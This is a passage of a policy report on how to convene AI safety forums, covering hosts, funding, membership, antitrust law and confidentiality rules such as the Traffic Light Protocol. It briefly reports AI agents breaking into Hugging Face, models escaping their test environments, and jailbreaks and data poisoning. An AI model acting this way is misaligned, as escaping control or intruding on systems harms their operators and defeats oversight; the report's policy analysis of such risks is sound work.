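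Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the founding companies, has also said that voluntary arrangements are not enough. In an essay of 30 November, he called for a law under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models and a regulator could block a dangerous release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Several bipartisan bills before Congress would require audits or testing. None has become law, and the administration has largely favoured voluntary measures led by the industry, as Tam notes in *United States*.

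California is closer to having a supervised alternative. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two laws the governor had recently signed. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety. The other creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November a group of experts recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. If the recommendation becomes law, a private body could still do much of the technical work, but the state would decide what counted as passing. This would resemble the FINRA arrangement more closely than SAFA does.

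A convenor who mainly wants a written standard may not need a new organisation. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academia and civil society to join work on a risk framework in an accredited American standards committee. Such a committee already has procedures for objections and votes, which a new forum would have to invent. Those procedures take time, so the committee suits questions on which practice has begun to settle. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI welcomes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, has the narrower purpose of turning existing standards into criteria that an outside assessor can check.

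### An independent convenor

Two think tanks, Brookings in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, run the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence. Senior officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States meet with experts from industry, universities and civil society. Brookings dates the 29th dialogue to 31 March 2026. It lists the 24th dialogue under November 2025, but the numbering suggests that this one took place a year earlier. If so, the group met four times a year from 2023 to 2025.

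This makes it one of the steadiest forums in the field. The American government changed in January 2025, and the officials and experts met again on 25 February. They had discussed safety institutes twice in 2024, but their five meetings after the change covered Latin America, a reporting framework for developers, national control over AI systems, the energy demand of data centres, and the uneven spread of AI's benefits. A think tank can change its agenda to suit its participants without asking anyone to sign an amendment, which probably helps it keep governments attending. It also means that a government that loses interest in an awkward subject can expect the forum to drop it.

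The hosts turn the discussions into reports with recommendations, and in December 2022 the participants reviewed governments' progress on an earlier report's recommendations. But Brookings can't require a developer to disclose anything or a government to adopt a proposal. An independent convenor is most useful before the parties are ready to commit, when an official may want to find out whether six other governments share a worry without making it her government's position.

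Independence also depends on donors. Brookings has for years disclosed general donations from technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Such donations don't prove that a company chose a topic or softened a report, but a convenor should ask who pays for the particular forum and whether a participant could end it by withdrawing a donation.

King Charles is an unusual example of the same type of host. He has no regulatory power, yet executives from six large technology companies came to Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch the Dumfries House principles. One principle is that AI developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harm. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles aren't designed to shape future regulation. The King can start a conversation because few executives would turn down his invitation,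 but somebody else has to find staff to write to the companies in six months and ask what they have done.

Convenors without power should track who attends. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, to the September meeting and its regional policy leader, Liam Booth-Smith, to the December launch. The launch was a reception in London, so Anthropic may have sent Booth-Smith because he is responsible for the region. But if companies send deputies instead of decision-makers to several working meetings in a row, they have probably concluded that nothing important will happen there.

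Personal sponsorship has a similar weakness. Hassabis proposed the body that became SAFA and is the best-known technology figure behind the Dumfries House principles, but he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of Google DeepMind and says he will spend more time on policy, so his initiatives may benefit from the change. They would be safer if someone who controls Google's budget had promised to continue them.

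### A universal body

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel in 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes how the panel and the Dialogue fit together. The panel must present its findings at every session, which gives governments common evidence before they debate policy. It published a preliminary report in July 2026 and has begun to publish thematic briefs.

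Only a UN-hosted forum gives every country a seat. This matters to the many states that have no frontier developer or safety institute but will use the models anyway. However, having so many members leaves little time for each to speak. If the UN's 193 member states shared two six-hour days equally, each delegate would have less than four minutes. Real sessions divide the work into themes and also include companies and civil society. No delegation could examine a developer's test method in such a setting.

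Agreement is also slow. The co-chairs of the Geneva session wrote in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The Dialogue's future after its current mandate is undecided, so delegates preparing for New York can't count on another session where they could hold others to their promises.

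Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, thinks the stakes justify something firmer. In The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, he argues that countries can't rely on ad hoc arrangements to share information about incidents. At the same conference, the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, rejected handing cybersecurity to slow-moving international institutions. Both have a point, because a small country may never hear about an incident if friendly countries share information only with each other, while an operator under attack needs a warning within hours. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the Geneva session, and the next session is ten months later.

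American reluctance is the larger obstacle, since most of the developers that would have to supply information are American companies. The Dialogue can help governments agree on aims and on what they expect developers to report, but exchanging the reports requires a smaller group with staff who can be reached at night.

### Who pays

Meetings cost much less than testing. A secretariat of a few people can organise quarterly sessions, but Hassabis wrote in his July proposal, quoted in The Straits Times, that a body able to test the most powerful models would need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to pay for talented staff and computing power. A convenor should therefore keep the two budgets separate. If a government or several foundations pay for the secretariat, developers can fund expensive tests without gaining control of the agenda and the minutes.

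Relying on one funder can change how people behave even if the funder never asks for anything. *AISN #86*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that AI safety groups avoid criticising Anthropic because they fear losing future grants and jobs. It describes Anthropic's leaders as roughly the sole funder of these groups. That looks overstated, since other large donors have paid for such work for years, and the Center had just led a public statement against Anthropic. The worry is still reasonable, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and its flotation in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Civil society groups and evaluators who attend a forum may soon get more of their income from people connected with one of the developers taking part.

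Spreading the cost over several companies helps, but a forum that needs every one of them remains fragile. Suppose three companies each pay a third of the budget, and each has a 0.9 chance of renewing next year, independently of the others. If the forum can't run without all three, its chance of surviving is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it has a reserve that can replace one missing share, the chance rises to 0.97. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, the weight a participant puts on the next round is 0.69 without the reserve and 0.92 with it. In that model, candour requires a weight of at least 0.8 when the others detect one concealment in four, so this forum meets the threshold only with the reserve.

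Several companies could stop paying at the same time if an auditor's harsh report offended them or a collapse in AI investment hit their budgets. A reserve that covers only one company's share would then run out quickly. The host can protect itself better by collecting several years' money in advance, or by setting each company's share by formula so that no one can bargain over it after an unwelcome finding. Compulsory fees, like those FINRA charges its members, are the most reliable source, but only a law can impose them on a company that would rather leave.

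Public money carries a different risk, because a new administration can cut it or tie it to other goals. Governments that share the cost of a secretariat could reduce this risk by staggering their funding commitments so that they don't all expire in the same year.

The table matches each purpose with a host. A convenor with several purposes may need several hosts, for example an association to develop a test and a public body to decide who must take it.

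| Purpose | Suitable host | Who should pay | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop measurement methods with many contributors | Government consortium | Government for the secretariat; members for their own work | A new administration changes the subject, and the earlier work leaves no public trace |
| Share technical practice among developers | Industry association | Members, through fixed fees | Members avoid judging one another, and some developers stay outside |
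| Set rules for developers and enforce them | Self-regulatory organisation under state supervision | Members, through compulsory fees | The body goes easy on its members; without supervision, an offender can also leave |
| Write a standard on a question where practice has settled | Accredited standards committee | Participants, with help for those who can't afford it | The text arrives after the technology has moved on |
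| Explore disagreements before governments commit themselves | Independent convenor | Several donors, for several years | Good conversation produces no commitments, or donors steer the agenda |
| Agree on broad aims among all countries | United Nations | Member states | Governments settle for vague wording and can't respond quickly |

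## Choosing members when few companies build frontier models

Because there are so few frontier developers, the host's choice of members affects everything else the forum does. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. Three are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Some practices that work well in ordinary trade committees, such as publishing averages to protect individual members, fail in a group this small.

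### What changes when there are only a few developers

Suppose a host asks three developers, A, B and C, how many months they expect to need before their models can do most of an AI researcher's work. They answer 6, 12 and 24, and the host publishes only the mean, 14. A multiplies 14 by 3, subtracts its own 6, and learns that the other two answers add up to 36, an average of 18. It now knows that its rivals expect to need a year longer than it does, on average. If C's chief executive has already mentioned 24 months in an interview, A can subtract that too and learn that B answered 12.

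Publishing the median instead doesn't help much, because the median is 12, so A and C each learn that one of their rivals answered 12, though not which one. Rounding works better. If the host says only that the mean is between 9 and 15 months, A can infer only that the others' average is between 10.5 and 19.5 months.

Outsiders can also work out individual answers when the membership changes. If a fourth developer joins the next round and answers 18 while the others repeat their answers, the mean rises from 14 to 15. Anyone with both reports can then calculate the newcomer's answer as 4 × 15 − 3 × 14 = 18. The same calculation can be done with the EU's aggregate forecasts.

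Each developer in a small forum can also threaten to leave. Losing one member makes little difference to an association of 300 companies, but a forum of three loses a third of its evidence, and the remaining two may question why they are still disclosing anything. A developer's leverage depends on how much it would lose by leaving. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a developer, in arbitrary units, and staying outside is worth 8 because it can still read the forum's published findings. It will then leave over any demand that lowers the value of membership by more than 2.

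A government can make it harder for companies to stay out. UGGC Avocats, a French law firm, notes that companies that decline the EU's Code of Practice may prove their compliance by other means, but the European Commission has announced stricter checks for them. Britain had no similar means of pressure when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of pre-release testing. Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to bargaining, but officials who negotiate with it now know that it can refuse to take part.

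Regulators depend on a few companies for expertise. In July 2026 the White House sent its draft standards for frontier models to the developers for comment, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found no public draft by the end of the month. Asking the developers is a sensible way to catch technical mistakes, but in this case it also let the companies the standards were meant for correct them before the public had seen them.

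Officials may depend on the same companies for their next job, a familiar route to capture. A specialist in testing frontier models has perhaps half a dozen potential employers who pay industry salaries, far fewer than a bank supervisor has, so annoying one is a greater risk. According to ETV Bharat, the companies behind SAFA approached Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as a possible head. The approach was not improper, but serving officials will have noticed that the companies can offer such jobs.

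Established companies can write rules that keep newcomers out, even unintentionally. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.01 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million. A rule can exempt small developers, as the safety chapter of the EU's Code does, but someone has to choose the threshold.

Anthropic has drafted a federal AI bill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on reporting by Politico, describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers might pay the salaries of the evaluators who judged whether these conditions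 were met.

Truthout regards the bill as lax, which is a different complaint from exclusion, since a high threshold would protect a small developer as much as Anthropic. The way the proposal reached Congress is more troubling for a convenor, because lawmakers had it before the public did and the details came out through the press. Anthropic replied that it had been advocating the same policies to federal and state lawmakers since June.

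### The dispute over who belongs

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want common standards and are prepared to start with three members. The argument for this is that each laboratory hurries because the others do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that laboratories could avoid a race to the bottom by working together on safety. A small group can also agree quickly, and these three train many of the models that cause the most concern. They don't need fifty other companies to work out how to stop a model from escaping during a test, but they may need those companies' consent if they want everyone to adopt the solution.

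Meta objects to the whole approach. When it refused to sign the EU's Code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He expected it to "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them, and he pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause. Mark Zuckerberg has since rejected industry-wide coordination too, and thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves.

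Meta's conduct is less consistent than its statements. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, signed the White House accord and, as CNA reports, took part in the December meeting that set the accord's deadlines. One explanation is that the accord asks each company to build its own controls and hire its own auditor, which Zuckerberg can accept, whereas the Code and SAFA would hold Meta to standards its rivals had helped to write. Meta is also among the companies that have confirmed that models escaped their test environments, which weakens his argument about incentives. A company bears only part of the loss when its model damages somebody else's systems, so its incentive to prevent it will usually be weaker than the public would like.

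Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that rules matter but distrusts the people writing them. The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes his blog post, which says the rules for such an important technology "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere competes with these companies and would gain from rules that were easy on smaller firms. But it also signed the EU's Code, which suggests that he objects to private rule-making by a few American companies more than to common rules.

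Developers of open models have a more technical worry, which is that a group made up entirely of closed developers might write rules that open developers cannot follow. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. A standard that required developers to withdraw a dangerous model within a day would therefore be easy to meet for a company that runs its models on its own servers and impossible for one that had published the weights. Closed developers might overlook this problem or disregard it. They can also make a good argument that an irreversible release calls for stricter testing beforehand, but open developers ought to be present for that discussion. Several of the strongest open developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and an American-led forum can hardly invite them to a session on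 Chinese attempts to copy American models.

Civil society groups think that even this argument is too narrow. The Global Network Initiative, which brings companies together with human rights groups, co-hosted a meeting on AI governance in February 2026. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports the participants' complaint that a few frontier companies dominate the debate about which risks are acceptable, although other people will bear the consequences. People who work with victims of online abuse said that they seldom had a meaningful part in debates about AI safety. Many participants, particularly from poorer countries, wanted attention paid to biased and discriminatory systems already in use and feared that a focus on frontier risks would crowd this out.

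These views come from people who chose to attend a civil society event, so they don't show how many others share the complaint. The point about consequences is valid whoever makes it. A laboratory engineer knows more than a victims' adviser about isolating a model during a test, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept.

The critics therefore need different things from a convenor. Gomez wants a share in writing the rules. The civil society groups want that too, but they also want a different agenda, which membership won't give them if the host has already fixed the topics. Meta mostly wants fewer common obligations, so changing the membership won't satisfy it.

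### Testing the remedies

Admitting more companies addresses Gomez's complaint more than it protects anonymity. If ten comparable developers took part, A would have to know eight rivals' forecasts to work out the ninth, but no host can find that many. A small firm that trains no frontier models has no forecast that would help disguise the others'. A larger meeting also includes more people who might leak what they hear, so the developers will probably say less.

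Separate tiers deal with this better. The few companies with dangerous secrets can discuss them in a small group, while a larger group that includes smaller companies, open developers and civil society debates the rules. The small group needs a published entry test, such as a model's results on agreed capability tests, and any company that passes should get in automatically, because existing members have a reason to keep rivals out. The small group should also have no power to adopt rules by itself, since otherwise the larger group will spend its meetings approving texts it can't change.

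An observer can tell whether officials have become too friendly with a company if she hears them talk, but companies may save awkward subjects for private conversations. The Australian consumer federation of the 1980s got much of its influence from draft papers and the right to join later. A host could also let observers attach a written dissent to the minutes. Observers need money for travel and staff time, or the seat will go to whichever group can already afford it.

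An outsider with a fixed term of several years is a better chair than members taking turns, since she can remember what members promised and doesn't compete with any of them. Rotation achieves rather little, though it looks fair. If three laboratories take turns, a laboratory is always in the chair, and if eight members serve a year each, the last waits seven years, by which time a small company may no longer exist.

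Published minutes help outsiders, including newcomers who may later have to follow the rules. But in a forum of three developers, a line such as "one member reported that a model had escaped" would lead journalists to all three. The minutes can safely record who attended, what they discussed and decided, and which members objected and why, but details of incidents should be kept elsewhere. Publishing more also gives members less reason to stay. In the earlier example, an outsider got 8 of the 10 units of benefit from reading the findings. Most hosts should accept this drawback, because keeping safety findings from non-members would make those companies' models more dangerous.

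None of these measures will stop a determined company from leaving. Keeping it in requires consequences for companies outside the forum, such as stricter checks by a regulator or the loss of government contracts.

### What rivals may discuss

Competition law limits what members can say in the dialogue. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or cut output as illegal per se, meaning that no justification can excuse them. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to companies that only exchange information, but a prosecutor can use the exchange as evidence of an unspoken agreement. The worst violations can lead to prison, and private parties who win a lawsuit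 can collect three times their losses.

The three forecasts illustrate why information matters legally. Once A knows it is about a year ahead of B, it can raise prices or postpone a launch with less fear of being overtaken. It can also spend the extra months on safety tests. Because the same knowledge makes A both safer and less competitive, a court can't easily permit one effect while forbidding the other.

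American agencies once had a numerical test for such exchanges. In 1996 guidance for health care, they promised not to challenge most surveys of prices and wages if an outside party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and no provider accounted for more than 25 per cent of it. They withdrew the guidance in 2023. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, urges the agencies to restore this safe zone and then extend it to more data that companies have pooled, made anonymous or delayed long enough. Three AI developers would fail the old test's conditions on number and share, since each would make up a third of a simple average, while five equal contributors would meet both.

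An agreement to slow down carries much more antitrust risk than a survey. A March 2026 article in Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis on national security, argued that uncertainty about antitrust discourages laboratories from working together on safety. A later Lawfare article that year, by the same author, argued that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the one most likely to cause antitrust trouble. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, generally welcomes collaboration in AI, but its list of harms to look for includes restricting output and suppressing innovation, both of which a pause does deliberately.

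Good motives may not protect developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and anyone who thought it dangerous in a particular trade had to take that up with Congress. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. They could try to show that their case is different by tying a delay to a specific failed test, but no court has ruled on such an agreement in AI.

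The table is a rough guide to the risk under American law. The host should still have a competition lawyer in the room, with permission to stop the discussion.

| Topic | Risk | Safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, attacks and attempts to steal weights | Low | Share technical details and leave out customers and commercial plans |
| Test methods | Fairly low | Publish the method and let each company decide how to act on its results |
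| Forecasts of capability | Moderate to high | Send them to an outside body, which publishes broad ranges after a delay |
| Release dates | High | Each company tells the government separately |
| Prices, pay and customers | High | Keep them off the agenda |
| An agreed slowdown or pause | Very high | Ask the government to require it by law |

The last row works because American courts protect rivals who jointly petition the government, even for a law that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a dispute between railroads and truckers. Developers may therefore jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, but they may not begin one together while they wait for an answer. An official's presence at the meeting wouldn't make such a pause lawful.

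European law forbids similar conduct, and an American exemption would not protect companies from it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009, in a case about Dutch mobile phone companies, that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a breach. This could matter soon because, according to Mondaq, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace frontier development.

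### The waiver and the defence bill

Dario Amodei asked for legal protection in his September essay, writing that the US government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Anthropic had already called on regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination they would permit. Amodei went further by also calling for slower development, which rivals can't arrange by exchanging technical notes.

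OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said so after the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Bloomberg report. The talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow or halt development. If so, Lehane and Amodei could both be right. Some antitrust experts also consider existing law sufficient, and several cite a statement in which the US authorities accepted that companies may share information on cybersecurity. That statement supports talks about cyberattacks but does not cover release schedules.

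Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. In September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation could keep out challengers while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. He called this a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. A month earlier, in an interview covered by Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases. An agreed slowdown would reduce the activity he took as evidence of competition. He declined to say whether four or five laboratories were enough.

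PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether the waiver could strengthen the position of the largest developers. Amodei called the request narrow, but Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

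In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors generally, and ITIF and the Mercatus Center both responded. The March Lawfare article suggested that the agencies could use such guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would reassure company lawyers, but guidance doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs seeking triple damages, and only Congress can give firmer protection.

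Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would not cover prices or, as described, an agreement to slow down. It is less clear whether it would cover forecasts, because an estimate of when a model might escape control also reveals how advanced the model is.

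The senators sought the antitrust exemption through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had secured its inclusion earlier in the year, and Bloomberg's source also said it was in the bill. House and Senate negotiators were still settling the final version in early December, so the exemption could still be dropped. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, wrote that negotiators might release the text within days and that three measures on exports to China had cleared the last hurdle to inclusion. On 4 December, the exemption was not yet law, and it was unclear whether it had survived the negotiations.

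Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a carve-out in the final text would very probably take effect. If the negotiators have dropped it, its sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats will hold both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A convenor holding a meeting before then should base the agenda on current law.

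## Setting the rules for secret information

Even when competition law allows participants to discuss a subject, they may have good reasons to keep what they know from others in the room. These reasons differ, so no single confidentiality rule will suit them all. Keeping everything secret for five years would prevent companies from warning anyone about a flaw they fixed in a week. But some information, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would still be dangerous if the host let all secrecy lapse after a year and someone could publish it.

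### Why participants withhold things

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's training methods usually qualify. A forum seldom needs them, since a company can explain how a safeguard failed without explaining how it trained the model. If the secret is the evidence, an auditor or a regulator can examine it and share only a conclusion with the other participants.

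An unpatched weakness needs to stay secret only until somebody fixes it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. This practice doesn't fit AI models well, because a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on several companies' models, and retraining may only partly fix it. The other affected developers should therefore hear about it immediately, and the end of the 90 days should trigger a review instead of automatic publication.

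Hazardous findings in biology, and some in cyber security, stay dangerous after the developer has fixed its model, because a method for making a virus spread more easily still works once the model refuses to describe it. Most participants need to know only that the model gave a novice real help with a certain stage of the work. The method should go only to the few people who need it to build a safeguard, and no disclosure deadline should apply to it.

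Criminal law protects classified intelligence, so only the government that classified it can decide to share it, and a forum can't vote to do so. In the United States, information on nuclear weapons design is restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private company's test. Anthropic worked around this with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could share with engineers without security clearance. The engineers used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations without needing to see the underlying secrets.

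Companies also withhold facts that could embarrass them or lose them a lawsuit. Disclosing these facts hurts the company but usually helps everyone else, so the case for secrecy is much weaker. It's better to limit how others may use a company's admission than to keep the fact secret. A 2005 American law does this for hospitals by keeping much of their analysis of medical errors out of court, but patients' original records stay available to the people suing. Companies will be tempted to call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, so a host should make them state their reason for withholding it.

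### The Chatham House Rule and non-disclosure agreements

The London think tank Chatham House says in its Chatham House Rule that participants are "free to use the information received", but may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of any other participant. *Chatham House Rule*, a guide by the American research institute RFF, points out that the rule keeps participants' identities confidential, but not what they say.

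Many participants overlook that the Rule lets others use what they say. If a developer describes a training method, a rival may copy it and a journalist may print it, provided that neither reveals who was there. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, ran expert dialogues on serious AI incidents under the Rule, then transcribed, anonymised and analysed them for a published report. That use was legitimate, but a company that expected the discussion to stay private would have been dismayed. The Rule also does little to conceal who said what when only three developers attend.

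The Chatham House Rule suits discussions of opinions and half-formed ideas, where an official wants to disagree with her minister's policy or an engineer with his employer's. The Rule includes no penalty for breaking it. Chatham House's code of conduct requires members to follow it, but other hosts have to set their own penalties. When the Rule isn't strict enough, Chatham House offers "off the record" meetings. People understand that phrase differently, so a host who uses it should write down what it means.

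A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that can cover the information itself, defining what is secret, who may see it, what they may do with it and for how long. Signing one also helps a company show that it took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret. If each pair of developers signed a separate agreement, six developers would need 15 contracts, so a forum should have one agreement that everybody signs.

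Contracts work poorly once a secret is out. A court can award damages, but it can't make a rival's engineers forget what they heard, and the owner may struggle to prove that they used it. A contract also can't override a court order or every right to report wrongdoing. Since 2016, for example, US federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

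### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cyber security teams have to decide every day how widely a warning may be shared. Many use the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. TLP has four labels, one with a stricter variant. The table adds examples from an imagined AI forum.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
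| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as those at the meeting | An official describes a break-in that investigators are still tracing |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organisation who need to know | A jailbreak that works on several developers' models |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning that lets clients protect their own systems |
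| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | A test method that attackers could learn to evade |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A weakness that developers have already fixed |

Whoever supplies the information chooses the label, and recipients need the supplier's explicit permission to share it more widely than the label allows. The labels are simple enough to use in an email subject line, but an AI forum could easily misuse three of them.

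A safety researcher who hears about a flaw under TLP:RED can't tell the engineer who could fix it. TLP:AMBER allows sharing with clients, which for a team with national responsibilities include its stakeholders and constituents under FIRST's definition. A safety institute could therefore reasonably pass an AMBER warning to power companies and hospitals. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the forum's community, and if nobody has defined that community, FIRST's default is the whole cyber security and defence community.

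The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year is about 6 per cent with six people and about 45 per cent with sixty.

The labels are instructions, not a contract, and FIRST says they aren't meant to affect freedom-of-information law. A forum that relies on them should include a promise to obey them in its members' common non-disclosure agreement.

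### Statutes, public records and secure rooms

A statute can bind officials to confidentiality even if they never signed a contract. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep confidential what they obtain in doing so. The interests it protects include trade secrets, public security, classified information and the effective implementation of the Act, which the European Commission's *Recital 167* also lists. The Article still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings. It binds officials more clearly than it binds rival companies in the dialogue, so companies still need a confidentiality agreement with each other.

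Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 favours companies because a regulator must show that it strictly needs the information, while a company can cause delays just by claiming that it is secret. He contrasts this with *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 case about a credit-scoring company. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company couldn't refuse to explain an automated decision just by invoking trade secrets, because an authority or a court had to weigh the interests on both sides.

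His criticism seems too strong for the companies in an AI forum. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse. The court case also concerned data protection law. But he is right that disclosing something to a regulator differs from publishing it, and that companies can exploit confusion between the two. He proposes giving a company 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If it failed, the regulator, but not the public, would see the material in a secure setting.

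Companies also worry about where their information goes after the regulator has it. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that draft EU rules on proceedings against model providers could expose source code and trade secrets to third parties, and asked for access only on a need-to-know basis. Under the rules the European Commission has since issued, a company facing preliminary findings always gets non-confidential versions of the documents cited in those findings, and the Commission decides on further access case by case. A developer that tells the AI Office about a flaw in a rival's model should therefore mark its own business secrets at once, because the rival may later read part of what it wrote.

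Regulators also have information to keep secret. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, an EU draft let the Commission make a provider switch off any logging that would record how officials used its model. A company that could see how officials tested its model might learn to prepare for the next test.

When a public body hosts the forum or receives its papers, journalists and rivals can request those papers under freedom-of-information laws. The American law exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information that its owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy, so officials should put that assurance in writing beforehand. EU law also protects commercial interests, unless an overriding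 public interest requires disclosure, so European officials cannot guarantee a company absolute secrecy.

Security clearances let people outside government see classified material if they also need it for their work. Vetting can take many months, and governments seldom clear foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the research staff at American developers. A cleared executive may be unable to tell any of her engineers what she learned. Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem with a tear line, which divides a report in two. The part below the line leaves out sources and methods so that uncleared readers can act on it. A forum should ask for this part before it asks for clearances.

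Secure rooms can also protect commercial secrets. An auditor can read a developer's files on a computer with no network connection and leave with only her notes, after the developer has checked them for trade secrets. The developer should not be able to remove her conclusions. European courts use a similar arrangement, the confidentiality ring, in which only named lawyers and experts see a rival's documents.

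### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has the best-known arrangement for sharing secrets between AI developers, an agreement that all its member companies signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling its scope and legal protections.

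The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who may be responsible and how they attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's capacity to act by itself.

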